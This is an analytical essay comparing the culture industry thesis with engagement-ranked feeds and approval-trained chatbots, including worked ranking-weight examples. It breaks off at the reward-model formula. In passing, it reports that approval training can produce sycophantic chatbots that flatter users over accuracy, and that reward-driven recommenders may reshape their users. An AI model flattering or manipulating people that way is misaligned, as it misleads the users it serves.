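# The culture industry thesis and the critique of engagement-optimized AI

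## The thesis, and the systems it is now applied to

"Culture industry" means commercially organized mass culture, such as the films, radio programmes, magazines and popular songs that companies make for very large audiences. Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno, two German philosophers living in exile in the United States, coined the term in the 1940s. In *The Culture Industry* (1944), a chapter of their book *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, they argued that the culture industry produces standardized goods, shapes the demand it claims to serve and treats its audience as material. Critics now make much the same argument against recommender systems, which pick what each person sees next on a video site or social network, and against chatbots trained to give answers that people approve of.

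Engineers explain what goes wrong in engagement-optimized systems with Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it. This explanation doesn't refer to capitalism or Hollywood, which raises the question of what, if anything, the culture industry thesis, a difficult social theory from the age of radio, adds to it.

### Two exiles and an unfinished chapter

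In 1930 Horkheimer became director of the Institute for Social Research in Frankfurt, which had begun as a Marxist study group. Less than three years later, Hitler was chancellor and the Gestapo had seized the Institute's building. Horkheimer went to Geneva, then in 1934 to New York, where Columbia University housed the exiled Institute, and in 1941 to the Los Angeles area, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Max Horkheimer*. The same encyclopedia's *Theodor Adorno* records that Adorno left Germany in 1934 and lived in Oxford, New York and southern California. *Data dependencies and funding prospects* (Pooley, 2021) traces part of the culture industry chapter to Adorno's studies of radio music in New York, where he had disagreed with the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld over measuring what listeners liked.

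*Language, Mythology, and Enlightenment* (Schmidt, 1998) quotes a letter that Horkheimer wrote in the summer of 1940, after he heard a speech by Hitler on the radio while travelling to Colorado. The voice struck him as a force of nature and a means of war, with no concern for truth. In the culture industry chapter, Horkheimer and Adorno compare what radio did for the Nazis to what the printing press did for the Reformation. They were describing American entertainment while a dictatorship was using the same technology, and much of their tone comes from that.

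The book first appeared in December 1944 as a mimeographed typescript of more than 300 pages, titled *Philosophical Fragments*, which went to the Institute's friends and associates. Querido, in Amsterdam, published the revised version in 1947. Adorno made the revisions, and Schmidt found that most of them removed Marxist vocabulary. In the opening chapter, "capitalism" became "the economic system" and "exploitation" became "injustice". Two other cuts matter more here. The 1944 chapter on the culture industry had ended with the words "to be continued", and the preface had promised later work on the positive aspects of mass culture. Both passages were removed, and Adorno and Horkheimer never finished the planned sequel. Readers of the printed book therefore encountered the argument as a final verdict, although it had first been presented as unfinished. Schmidt also warns against expecting two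 exiles of the 1940s to do a later generation's thinking for it, a reasonable caution when applying their thesis to software.

Horkheimer and Adorno used the phrase "mass culture" in their drafts. Adorno's 1960s essay *Culture Industry Reconsidered* explains that they dropped it because defenders of the business could take it to mean a modern folk art that rises spontaneously from the masses. They chose "culture industry" to rule out that reading from the start and to make clear that the products come from above, more or less according to plan, and that the customer is the object of the business, not its king.

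Adorno added in the same essay that nobody should take the word "industry" too literally. He used it to mean the standardization of the product itself, as with the Western, whose pattern every moviegoer knows, and the rationalization of distribution. He did not mean that studios make films strictly as factories make cars, since individual forms of production survive in them. He compared the culture industry to an office that is organized along industrial lines but manufactures nothing.

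This looser sense of "industry" could extend to a video site. Millions of people make the videos, while the company that runs the site makes few of them and organizes who sees what. The literal sense, an assembly line, would not fit such a site. Chatbots come closer to it, because the company's own system produces the content.

### The argument in five steps

The chapter is hard to follow because it seldom sets out its argument step by step. It piles up examples from films, songs, cars and advertisements, and the reader has to work out the argument from them.

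A studio cannot know whether a new film will make money, so it relies on what has made money before. Adorno and Horkheimer write that film-makers distrust any manuscript "not reassuringly backed by a bestseller" and that the business as a whole shuts out the untried. They date this habit to the years just before the First World War, when film companies deliberately began to accept the public's needs as recorded at the box office, which hardly anyone had thought necessary in the pioneering days.

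If every producer copies what has sold, products grow alike. This is standardization, the fixing of cultural products to proven patterns, and the chapter's examples extend it to small details. The ending of a film is clear from its opening, short stories keep to an average length, specialists work out the jokes in an office, and the hero's brief fall from grace fits any plot. A songwriter may break the rule about the number of beats more readily than use an unfamiliar harmony. Orson Welles broke the rules of the trade, and Horkheimer and Adorno reply that the industry forgave him because his departures looked calculated and so confirmed the system. But if conformity and deviation both count in favour of the claim, no film could count against it, so anyone testing for sameness has to say beforehand what variety would look like.

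The third step concerns the differences that customers do see, which Horkheimer and Adorno argue companies stage. In their view, the contrast between Chrysler's cars and General Motors' is basically an illusion that keeps up the appearance of competition and choice, as is the contrast between Warner Brothers and Metro Goldwyn Mayer films. The gap between A films and B films, or between magazines at different prices, has less to do with content than with sorting customers, whom research departments divide by income into red, green and blue areas on a chart. Everyone gets something suited to their type, so that nobody escapes. They say personality is mass-produced too, and compare it to Yale locks, which differ by fractions of a millimetre. The usual term for this is pseudo-individualization, the appearance of free choice or novelty in standardized products.

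The studios replied that they gave people what they wanted. Adorno and Horkheimer grant that the public favours the system, but call that favour "a part of the system and not an excuse for it". People who have grown up on what the studios supply come to ask for more of it, and the producers cite those requests as their justification. Adorno and Horkheimer call this a circle of manipulation and "retroactive need", meaning that the supply produces the demand it is said to answer.

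Short summaries of the thesis tend to omit two qualifications. First, influence runs both ways. Adorno says the culture industry could scarcely exist without adapting to the masses. Second, demand is shaped by work as well as by supply. The chapter argues that people come home from mechanized work needing rest, so they look for pleasures that require no effort, and these end up resembling the work they were fleeing. Part of the demand therefore comes from the factory and the office, and changing only the films would not remove it.

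Most readers forget the last step of the argument, where Adorno and Horkheimer deny that audiences are simply fooled. Their closing sentence says that consumers feel compelled to buy and use the industry's products "even though they see through them". They compare moviegoers to people whom barkers drew into a fairground booth, and who met the disappointment inside with a brave smile because they had known in advance what would happen. One "has to" have seen *Mrs. Miniver*, a hit film of the day. They predict that if most cinemas and radio stations closed, people would probably not lose very much, and would feel no great urge to go once nothing obliged them to. Adorno later wrote, more harshly, that people want a deception they can see through because they sense that life would be intolerable without satisfactions that are really none at all. So the common objection that ordinary people are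 not such dupes does not count against the thesis. It is harder to explain why people keep using what they distrust, and to decide whether "compelled" is the right word for it.

The chapter supports its claims with well-chosen and often funny examples, but no measurements. Adorno later conceded that thorough research had not produced an airtight case for the regressive effects of particular products. He thought an imaginative experiment might do better, but then fell back on the saying that steady drops hollow the stone, which assumes that repeated exposure has an effect. The companies that run today's systems could test that assumption, because they keep records of individual behaviour that no film studio had and can show different things to randomly chosen groups of users and compare the results.

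### Recommender systems, engagement and approval training

A recommender system is software that predicts how each user will respond to items and ranks them accordingly. Platforms use these systems because their catalogues are far too big for anyone to look through. When a person opens a video app, the system first cuts millions of videos down to perhaps a few hundred candidates, such as those from accounts the person follows or those watched by people with similar histories. A statistical model then estimates how likely the person is to click on each candidate, watch it to the end or send it to a friend. The system combines these estimates into a score for each video and shows the highest-scoring ones. It logs what the person does next as training data for the next version of the model. None of these steps requires judging whether a video is true, well made or good for anybody. But the company's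 staff choose which responses to predict and how much weight each one carries, and that decision matters a great deal.

Those responses are collectively called engagement, which includes clicks, watch time, replies, return visits and other behaviour that a service records. Companies rely on engagement because it is cheap to collect and arrives within seconds, whereas asking people whether they were glad of what they saw is slow, and few of them answer. It is also closely tied to revenue, since a service that sells advertising has more to sell the longer people stay. But engagement is coarse evidence of what is good for a person. Someone who sets aside an hour for a lecture and someone who loses an hour to clips at one in the morning may record the same watch time, and angry replies also count as engagement. Many services also use surveys and buttons for hiding unwanted items, so engagement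 is rarely the only thing a ranking depends on.

Approval training changes the chatbot itself. A chatbot starts as a language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. At that stage it writes fluently but does not reliably answer questions. To improve it, the company shows people two answers to the same request and asks which is better. It uses many thousands of these comparisons to train a second program, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. The company then adjusts the chatbot over many rounds to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Some companies also use customers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, or have another model rate answers under written instructions. The weakness of this training is that raters see an answer for a few minutes and never learn whether the advice worked out, so a flattering answer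 can win the comparison. This may lead to sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users or praising them at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

Approval and engagement are different, although critics often conflate them. A company can train a chatbot on raters' approval without measuring how long customers use it, and a recommender system can hold people's attention for hours with material they would rate badly if asked. Approval training is also only a part of how companies build chatbots. For mathematics and programming, they rely heavily on tasks where a computer can check the answer and approval plays no role. Approval training directly changes the system that produces the material, while a recommender system selects from what others have made and affects what they make next only indirectly, by giving some work an audience.

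### Goodhart's law and three tests

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, states that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once somebody optimizes it. For example, if a call centre pays its staff for short calls, calls will get shorter, but partly because staff hang up on the customers with the hardest problems.

The systems just described optimize engagement and approval as proxies for the good of the user. Both the engineers and the two philosophers need some idea of that good, and neither group can simply infer it from what people choose. Adorno speaks of the "real interests" of human beings, which can be read as whatever people would want if they judged freely and with adequate knowledge. Both accounts face the difficulty of saying what those interests are, so it gives neither an advantage.

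A sceptic could say that the rest of the thesis restates Goodhart's law in denser prose. A studio that films only what resembles last year's hits is also optimizing a proxy, box-office takings. Three tests can show whether the thesis adds to Goodhart's law or only rewords it.

One is prediction. Someone who accepts the thesis should expect an effect that someone relying only on Goodhart's law would miss. The obvious candidate is retroactive need. In its simplest form, the Goodhart diagnosis treats what users want as fixed and identifies a problem when the measure diverges from it. But if the system changes what its users want, an effect known as preference shift, the want and the measure might continue to agree, and someone looking for a gap would find nothing wrong. The effect also has to appear in the evidence, because a distinctive prediction that fails adds nothing.

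The thesis could also contribute a different account of what went wrong. On the Goodhart diagnosis, the problem is an imperfect measure under heavy pressure, which sounds like a mistake its makers would be glad to correct. Adorno and Horkheimer rejected explanations of that kind in their own day. When defenders of the film and radio business attributed its uniformity to technology, the two replied that it came from the function of technology in the economy of the time. Applied to software, the claim would be that the measure worked, because the company wanted attention it could sell and got it. Establishing this would take more than the observation that companies like profit; it would take something like a company that knew of a measure better for its users and rejected it because of what it would cost.

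The thesis can also be tested by the remedy it implies. An engineer who blames the proxy will look for a better one or optimize the present one less hard. If the fault lies in the purpose of the business, the company may use a better measure for the same purpose, and reform has to change who owns the company, how it earns its money, or even the working day that sends people home wanting nothing that takes effort. The chapter proposes no reforms, so its readers have to work out which ones it implies. If those turn out to be the same changes an engineer would propose, the thesis fails this test.

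## Who reads algorithms as a culture industry, and what they claim

Writers who apply the culture industry thesis to software differ over how much of it they keep. In *100 billion rows per second* (2016), the media theorist Lev Manovich used the term "culture industry" without the thesis's accusation. He argued that the industry had entered a new stage, "media analytics", after mass printing, broadcasting and the early web. In this stage, companies use software to analyse every song, post or product they carry and every recorded action of their users, then use the results to decide what each person will see. The Echo Nest, whose software helped Spotify recommend music, had analysed more than 36 million songs, and Facebook was choosing posts for each of its 1.5 billion users.

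Manovich noticed that the leaders of this stage were Google, Amazon and Facebook, which had developed alongside the web, rather than film studios or publishers. They mostly optimized how people found, bought and used culture, and much less how anyone made it. They had also reached ordinary conversation between friends, which the industry of the 1940s had left alone and which now ran through their interfaces and ranking systems.

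Manovich then told readers expecting a critique of capitalism that he would not offer one. He argued that the statistical methods have no built-in ideology, because advertisers, cancer researchers, spies and election campaigns all use the same ones. That is a fair point about the methods, but Horkheimer and Adorno could have accepted it. They blamed the function of technology in the economy, in a passage that Manovich partly quotes at the head of his essay. A method for sorting users into groups doesn't determine what a company does with the groups. Manovich also wrote that nobody had yet studied the cultural effects systematically, so his essay documents the scale of the new stage but draws no conclusion about its effects.

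### Personal playlists and the problem of variety

Saturnino Expósito Reyes (2023), in *Dialéctica de la Ilustración en tiempo de la razón algorítmica*, makes the accusation that Manovich withheld. He argues that the big music streaming services all carry more music than anyone could hear in a lifetime, so they can't win customers with a larger catalogue and compete on recommendations instead. In his view, they really sell the impression that somebody made this playlist for you, which is a new form of pseudo-individualization.

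He shows how Spotify creates the impression. The service records what a listener plays, skips, repeats and saves, and uses this to build a "taste profile" that scores the listener's attachment to each artist. Every Monday it issues Discover Weekly, a list of thirty songs the listener has not yet played on Spotify. To make the list, the software finds playlists containing songs the listener already likes, picks out the songs that are new to the listener, and keeps those that fit the profile. It gives more weight to Spotify's own playlists and to those with many followers. Much of the "personal" list therefore comes from what is already popular with other people. Spotify also sells listeners' attention to brands, which can put their logos on playlists or sponsor videos that give users of the free version thirty minutes without advertisements for watching.

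Expósito Reyes thinks listeners accept this freely, because the catalogue overwhelms them and they want help. But he fears that people will gradually come to resemble their profiles, because the service deals only with the profile. His sources can't establish such a preference shift. Most of them describe how the platforms work, and some of these descriptions come from Spotify's own advertising pages. They are good evidence of what the company records and sells, but they contain nothing about what happened to any listener's taste.

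Changes in production since the 1970s pose another difficulty for the culture industry thesis. Ömer Ersin Kahraman's conference abstract *Algorithms and the (New) Culture Industry* ties the original thesis to "Fordism", the mass production of identical goods on the model of Henry Ford's car plants. After the economic crisis of 1973, companies turned to more varied goods for smaller groups of buyers. Cable television split the audience into clusters in the 1980s, and Netflix now tailors its service to each subscriber. Kahraman calls the resulting customer a "mass individual" and thinks the old critique still applies, but the abstract gives no data for this. If companies now make their money from variety, anyone defending the standardization claim has to show that the variety is shallow. A profile for every subscriber could be a finer version of the old colour-coded chart of customer groups,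 or it could be a real improvement in what people get.

### From content to attention

Rong-Fu Mao (2026), in *The Culture Industry in the Algorithmic Age*, avoids this difficulty by arguing that the thesis was mainly about who organizes experience. Immanuel Kant held that the mind itself fits sensory impressions under general concepts, a process he called schematism. Horkheimer and Adorno said that the industry had taken over this process and delivered experience to its customers already sorted. A company could do that with a varied catalogue as well as a uniform one.

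Mao updates the idea using the work of Bernard Stiegler, a French philosopher of technology. People listening to a tune have to retain the notes that have just gone by while the next ones sound. Stiegler pointed out that recordings and films also retain experience, outside anyone's head, and that companies can manufacture this stored experience, repeat it exactly and decide when people encounter it. He called it "tertiary retention". Film and television companies used it to synchronize enormous audiences, as when billions of people follow the same match at the same moment. In Mao's account, the industry has moved from standardizing content to organizing attention and memory. Platforms no longer need to synchronize everyone. They collect the traces that each person leaves, such as viewing times, likes and locations, and adjust what that person encounters next.

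This version survives the objection about variety, but it is harder to prove wrong than the claim that films are all alike. School timetables also organize attention, so the newer claim is uninformative until somebody specifies what the organizing does to people. Mao offers two cases. One is Cambridge Analytica, a firm that used Facebook data to build personality profiles of voters and send them tailored political messages, as the public learned in 2018. Mao describes the method but gives no measurement of whether the messages changed anyone's vote. The other is TikTok, where Mao cites a 2025 study by Baumann, Rahwan and Czaplicka as finding that the recommendations quickly concentrate on topics a user already favours. Mao concludes that the platform amplifies and fixes the interest itself, but the finding, as Mao reports it, covers only what the app shows, not what the user wants.

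Mao's remedy is unusually concrete for this literature. Laws, institutions and technical design should put gaps and delays into the stream of recommendations, and open shared online spaces where people can learn from and look after one another. Mao doesn't ask people to give up digital life, because Stiegler thought that any technology could be both poison and cure. Engineers could already build the delays, but the shared spaces would be harder because Mao expects companies and states to keep trying to take them back.

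In *Totally Administered Heteronomy*, published in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, Reeves and Sinnicks (2023) apply the argument about attention to particular buttons and settings. Streaming services start the next episode by default as soon as the credits roll, so viewers lose the moment when they might have decided to stop, and even the few idle minutes the credits used to give them. One service category is called "Binge-Worthy Series". On social networks, the "like" button encourages people to judge what they read, and before long what they say and think, by their own preference. The argument would easily extend to the thumbs-up under a chatbot's answer.

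Much of this would be familiar to an engineer worried about proxies. Reeves and Sinnicks observe that people may be grateful in the long run for having been challenged, while the algorithms work in the short run, when almost everyone would rather hear that they are right. They go further than the engineer in explaining why short-run preferences prevail. They adopt Adorno's point about tired workers and add that shallow distraction suits both entertainment companies and employers. Readers can check the interface features for themselves, but the link to tiring work is an interpretation. It is testable, because if it is right, autoplay should be harder to resist after a draining shift than on a free day. Reeves and Sinnicks also overstate their case when they say that social media feeds have the "single aim" of prolonging engagement, since rankings rarely depend on engagement alone.

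### Chatbots and generated music

The literature that applies the thesis to chatbots is recent and small, although chatbots resemble a film studio more closely than recommender systems do. In *Educação, tecnologia e formação crítica*, a master's dissertation from the Federal University of Goiás in Brazil, Gabriela Miranda (2026) argues that ChatGPT works by the mechanisms Horkheimer and Adorno found in the culture industry, including repetition, calculation and standardization, and that its use puts students' critical thinking and autonomy at risk. She adds that because anyone with a phone can use it for free, rich and poor look more equal than they are. Her argument is mainly theoretical, though she draws on other researchers' figures about how people use ChatGPT.

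Studios draw on past work to avoid losing money. Language models also draw on past work, but they would do so even if a charity built them. Commercial pressure enters more clearly when models are trained for approval, so the culture industry thesis seems to apply better to that training than to statistical repetition.

Most of the attention has nonetheless gone to repetition. Jakob Hayner (2025), in *Maschinendämmerung*, recalls Horkheimer and Adorno's wider warning that technological development reduces reason to reproducing what already exists, and asks what role art should have alongside AI. Exit in English's *AI and The Culture Industry* (2024), a political essay, claims more bluntly that these systems can produce only new combinations of characters, monsters and plots, never anything new, and that this makes them ideal for an industry that lives on variations. It is plausible that they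 suit such an industry, since a studio can now generate hundreds of monsters within hours. But the claim that they can't produce anything new is much too strong. Human screenwriters also recombine existing material, and the essay's test, whether the result has "a different quality", doesn't give readers a way to distinguish recombination from novelty. The claim also doesn't fit systems that companies train by checking whether an answer is correct, since that training rewards solving the problem whether or not the solution resembles anything in the data.

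In *Synthetic media and computational capitalism*, a peer-reviewed article, David Berry (2025) argues from within critical theory that generative systems differ in kind from earlier machines, which copied works that people had made. Generative systems produce works that never had a human original, and Berry expects this to change what people understand by "authentic". His most concrete example is from music, where entrepreneurs use software to generate endless variations of ambient tracks, set bots to play them around the clock, and collect the small payment that a service such as Spotify makes for each stream. He cites an estimate that artificial listening might have accounted for up to 10% of all streams in 2021.

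Generating music streams without listeners is mostly an example of Goodhart's law. Streams are used to measure listening, and payment depends on them, so people find ways to produce streams without any listening. The practice fits the culture industry thesis less well, because Horkheimer and Adorno were concerned with what an industry does to its audience, and these tracks have no audience.

### Old anxieties about new machines

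David Hesmondhalgh, who studies media and music at the University of Leeds, makes the most substantial objection to this way of writing about streaming. *Streaming's Effects on Music Culture* (2021) collects five common complaints: that streaming turns music into a tool for sleeping or exercising, makes it bland, makes listeners passive, shortens songs and discourages discovery. Hesmondhalgh mainly criticizes the journalist Liz Pelly, who wrote that Spotify wanted to turn all music into "emotional wallpaper", along with academics who take similar views.

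Hesmondhalgh shows that critics have been saying such things for a century. In 1917 an essayist compared the bad listener to a cabbage. After the Second World War, record companies sold albums called *Music for Dining* and *Music for Reading*, and rock fans later despised that music as soft and smooth. Hesmondhalgh notes that people associate both words with femininity. In 2000 a British politician complained of "acoustic wallpaper" and wanted to ban piped music in bus stations and swimming pools. Hesmondhalgh thinks these complaints rest on an ideal of art that serves no purpose outside itself, which would rule out lullabies and dance music. Stan Erraught (2023), who draws on Adorno, likewise grants that people have always used music for purposes that philosophers of art did not approve of.

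The complaint's age doesn't refute it. Adorno was one of the people complaining, and a defender could say that the complaint recurs because the industry keeps giving people reason to make it. Hesmondhalgh argues more convincingly that many critics seem uninterested in what listeners do. He cites an analysis of 5,000 users of a music recommendation service over a year, in which people who took up Spotify played more artists, songs and genres that were new to them than they had before. He also points out that songs began to get shorter around the turn of the century, well before streaming.

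Some of his criticism fits the philosophers discussed above, though he was not answering them. Expósito Reyes sets Taylor Swift and Bad Bunny against Bob Dylan and the Cuban singer Silvio Rodríguez as though the ranking were obvious. He also likens people wearing earphones at the gym to Odysseus's rowers, whose ears were plugged with wax so that they couldn't hear the Sirens, but he didn't ask any gym-goers about this. The criticism applies less to Mao, who says at the outset that the thesis is not mainly about taste.

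The best reply to Hesmondhalgh comes from research he recommends. In Nancy Hanrahan's focus groups, students and young professionals all claimed eclectic tastes but could not describe anything they had heard as different. This is roughly what one would expect from listeners experiencing pseudo-individualization. However, the work was exploratory, and people may hear a difference that they can't put into words. We also don't know whether record buyers in 1975 would have been any better at describing one.

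Hesmondhalgh has since studied listeners and musicians directly. In *Living with music in the digital age*, Hesmondhalgh and Campos Valverde (2025) draw on diaries that people in England kept in 2023. One diarist, Theo, put on music to get through his work, and fell asleep to old Disney songs edited to sound as if playing in the next room. He was using music for a purpose, but it also moved him and brought back his childhood. In *What do musicians think of digital platforms*, Hesmondhalgh and Kaye (2025) ran focus groups with musicians and heard ambivalent and even positive views alongside the familiar criticisms. In *Subjectivity, culture and the datafication of music*, Hesmondhalgh (2025) questions the theory, which he finds in the work of Eric Drott and Robert Prey, that collecting data about listeners harms them by shaping what kind of selves they become. Expósito Reyes cites Prey and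 makes a similar claim about profiles, so the objection applies to him too.

### Influence and resemblance

Some technical critics of engagement make arguments that resemble Horkheimer and Adorno's. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has argued that a system rewarded for clicks may learn to change its users into people whose clicks are easier to predict. Jonathan Stray, who studies recommender systems, wants their builders to consider users' well-being as well as engagement. The culture industry chapter clearly influenced Manovich, Expósito Reyes, Mao, Reeves and Sinnicks, and Miranda, who all quote or cite it. Without a similar citation from Russell or Stray, we can safely claim only a resemblance.

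The resemblance is easy to explain without influence. Someone who knows how a program learns from rewards can see, without a theory of capitalism, that changing the user is one way to collect more of them. The suspicion is more credible because people with very different training can reach it. But this weakens the hope that retroactive need will set the thesis apart, since engineers may be able to predict the same effect with their own tools. They would be less likely to think of the tired worker who wants nothing demanding in the evening, or to conclude that the company got what it wanted.

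## How measured response guides production

Retroactive need requires a loop in which people respond to what companies supply, and their response influences what companies supply next. Engineers can describe the software version of this loop in detail, including the arithmetic, while Horkheimer and Adorno gave the Hollywood version only a few sentences.

Adorno and Horkheimer describe film companies accepting the public's needs "as recorded at the box-office", then complain about what such a record omits. The heads of the industry, they write, judge by hits and "wisely never have recourse to the judgment of truth". They are equally brief about the colour-coded research charts, adding only that propagandists use the same technique. They also note that a telephone subscriber can answer back while a radio listener can't. They come closest to a theory of measurement in a passage about film stars,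 where the public calls for Mickey Rooney in preference to Greta Garbo and the industry "submits to the vote which it has itself inspired". They don't explain who measured the public's preferences or what studios did with the results.

### Tickets, ratings and George Gallup

Studios noticed what sold. According to *The Hollywood Studio System in 1940-1941*, MGM made a Hardy Family picture with Rooney every four to six months, and the studio's series films were its most profitable releases. Other studios also built their schedules around proven pairings of star and genre, such as Bette Davis melodramas at Warner Brothers.

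Ticket sales were weak evidence of why people went to the cinema. The largest studios owned theatre chains, and they made independent theatres take weaker films to get the stronger ones. By July 1940 more than half of all bookings involved double bills, and a ticket to one didn't show which film the customer wanted to see. Horkheimer and Adorno mention unemployed people who went to the cinema to keep cool in summer and warm in winter, and ticket sales included them too.

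Studios supplemented the receipts with fan mail, sneak previews and the opinions of theatre owners. Adolph Zukor, the head of Paramount, liked to sit in a theatre and turn round to watch the audience's faces, according to Notre Dame News' *George Gallup in Hollywood*. These methods were haphazard, but studios that controlled the market didn't need better ones, and their executives preferred to trust their own intuition. The culture industry chapter similarly describes executives as refusing to make anything that differs from "their own ideas about consumers, or above all themselves".

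Radio had no ticket sales to count, so survey firms telephoned households to ask what they were listening to. Sponsors used the resulting ratings to decide which programmes to keep paying for. Ratings measured the size of an audience but not what had attracted it. The advertising agency Young & Rubicam, where the pollster George Gallup was director of research, went further by using a mechanical device to track listeners' interest over the course of a programme.

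Gallup took his methods to Hollywood in 1940, under an exclusive contract with the studio RKO. In Columbia University Press' *An Interview with Susan Ohmer*, the film historian describes how he used census data to build a cross-section of the filmgoing public, including farm families, people on low incomes and children as young as 12. His interviewers asked about a film's title, cast and story separately, so that a studio could learn which appealed. The trade columnist Red Kann, in *On the March*, called the crucial question the "Want-To-See Test", which asked people whether they wanted to see a film badly enough to pay for it. Kann mocked the whole enterprise as a tour of Utopia, where producers never stumble.

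Some of Gallup's findings contradicted what the industry believed about its customers. Hollywood often estimated that women were 70% of ticket buyers, and it had made many pictures for them. But Time reported that Gallup had found men made up 54% of moviegoers under 30, an age group that accounted for about two-thirds of the audience. Gallup also put weekly attendance at 54 million, while the industry habitually claimed 80 million. Ohmer points out that Gallup's surveys revealed the opinions of teenagers and working-class viewers, whom the studios had overlooked. In these cases, measurement could interrupt the loop that Horkheimer and Adorno described, because producers learned of an audience they hadn't imagined.

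This research probably didn't steer much of what Hollywood made. Studios and independent producers used it almost exclusively for expensive pictures. B films, the cheap second halves of double bills, made up as much as half the output of Warner Brothers, RKO and Fox, and *The Hollywood Studio System in 1940-1941* describes them as "ruthlessly formulaic". Audience research was therefore used least on Hollywood's most standardized films. Studios made them to a formula because it was cheap and because theatres had to take them. The research charts in the culture industry chapter were real, but in 1944 they did less to make films alike than the executives' habits and control of the theatres did.

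### Predict, weight, add up and sort

A feed makes the same kind of decision as a theatre manager choosing next week's programme, but it makes a separate one for each visitor, within moments, and uses a formula. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gives the clearest general account in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023). The system gives each post a weighted sum of its predictions and sorts the posts by the result:

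score = Σ w_k × P(action k)

Here P(action k) is the predicted probability that this person will take an action, such as liking or commenting on the post, and w_k is the weight the company has chosen for that action. Σ means that the system adds up the products for all the actions it predicts.

Suppose a feed that counts only likes and comments has two posts to rank for the same person. One is a friend's holiday photograph, which the person is quite likely to like but unlikely to comment on. The other is a complaint about a new parking scheme, which they are less likely to like but more likely to comment on. The feed gives a like a weight of 1.

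| Post | P(like) | P(comment) | Score if a comment weighs 30 | Score if a comment weighs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photograph | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.50 | 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25 |
| Parking complaint | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 + 0.60 = 0.65 | 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15 |

The complaint ranks first when comments have a weight of 30, and the photograph ranks first when the weight is 5. The order flips at exactly 15. Someone at the company chose the weight, and changing it reorders the posts even though the posts and the person's predicted behaviour stay the same.

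In 2010, Facebook's engineers still used their own judgment to weight content in the feed, deciding, for example, how much more a photograph should count than text. In early 2018 the company introduced a measure called "meaningful social interactions", which weighted people's responses instead. According to internal documents that Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, reported for CNN, a like earned 1 point, a reaction emoji or a plain reshare 5, and a reply to an event invitation 15 (30 in The Wall Street Journal's account). A "significant" comment, message or reshare earned 30, and a comment could qualify with as few as five different words or symbols. The company then adjusted the total for how close the two people were, multiplying it by 0.3 if they were strangers. These points scored interactions that had already happened, but according to Narayanan's reconstruction, the feed ranked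 posts by applying the weights to predicted interactions.

Facebook settled on the numbers in little more than a month. It surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. It also ran experiments in which some posts got a few more likes or comments than they otherwise would have, and used the results to predict how many more posts their authors would write. Unlike a film studio, which pays its writers, Facebook depends on its users to supply most of what other users see, and it was measuring which responses would keep them posting.

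Professional content producers adjusted as well. The Wall Street Journal's report on the same documents, *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), describes an email from Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed. He complained that a divisive list about white people had drawn 16,000 comments, while articles on animals and self-care had trouble reaching readers. One Polish party's social media managers estimated that the new ranking had led them to go from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80% negative. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that they tried not to attack their opponents so harshly, but "you use what works".

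This is the best evidence that a ranking formula can guide production without anyone ordering a particular product. It rests on what publishers and parties said about themselves, and a party whose messages have become nastier has an obvious reason to blame Facebook. But Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India and recorded them in internal reports that the company had not meant to publish.

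Until 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how likely people were to click on them, which Narayanan links to a flood of misleading and sexualized thumbnails. YouTube then switched to expected watch time, which counts an unopened video as zero minutes. Suppose one video has a 10% chance of a click and holds those who click for one minute, while another has a 4% chance and holds them for five. The first ranks higher by clicks, but the second ranks higher by expected watch time, with 0.2 minutes to the first's 0.1. The change gave video makers who want an audience a reason to work on the video as well as the thumbnail. This was an improvement, although watch time is still only a proxy.

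### A current feed in detail

X, formerly Twitter, is the best-documented large feed today. In *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan called the company's 2023 release of its formula the first by a major platform. He welcomed the fact that the formula did not appear to predict how long people would linger over a post. He argued that people stare at things they would never choose to share, so a feed that rewards staring will fill with trash.

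The feed now also predicts whether a user will pause on a post, one of fifteen predicted actions listed in the technical description that X (2026) published in May. Others include enlarging a photograph and opening the author's profile. Four carry negative weights: marking the post "not interested", and muting, blocking or reporting its author. X says it has removed every hand-made rule about what makes a post relevant, and that a model related to its chatbot Grok now learns what is relevant from each person's history.

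Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reported that X also released the weights themselves on 13 August 2026. According to Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, a like had a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, a follow 4, a reply 5, and copying the link to a post 20. The blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the weights multiply the predicted behaviour of one viewer, not a count of past actions, and that rare actions need large weights to make any difference. Many users therefore misread the weights when they concluded that one copied link equals forty likes. If a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.1% chance of copying its link, the like adds 0.025 to the score and the link adds 0.02.

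The full model makes about sixty predictions for each post, including how many seconds a person will look at it, and each predicted second adds 0.004 to the post's score. X then multiplies the scores of most posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow by 0.75, and lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author so that one prolific writer can't fill the feed. Like Facebook in 2018, X favours acquaintances, raising the weight on a reply to an original post from 5 to 20 if the two people follow each other.

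These numbers change often. By about the start of December, a like had a weight of 0.708, and the weight on "not interested" had gone from −43.2 in August to −55.72, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a reading of the latest code by a user named Mick. X had also added labels for posts that seem to fish for replies, shares or clicks. A labeled post would lose the points for the type of response it sought, though Mick couldn't confirm that this rule was already in force. X's staff publish a formula, people write posts to suit it, and the staff revise the formula to stop them. Producers in the 1940s also tried to please the box office, but their studios couldn't change how much each ticket counted.

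Much less is known about the current weights at other companies. Narayanan compared the large platforms in 2023 and found far more similarities than differences between their systems, although they relied on different signals. TikTok, for instance, gave a lot of weight to whether people watched a video to the end, which may be why clips under 15 seconds still dominated the app after it allowed longer ones.

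### The reward model as a customer

The reward model used in approval training gives every answer a score, r. The standard formula turns the gap between the scores of two answers, a and b, into the probability that a rater will prefer a:

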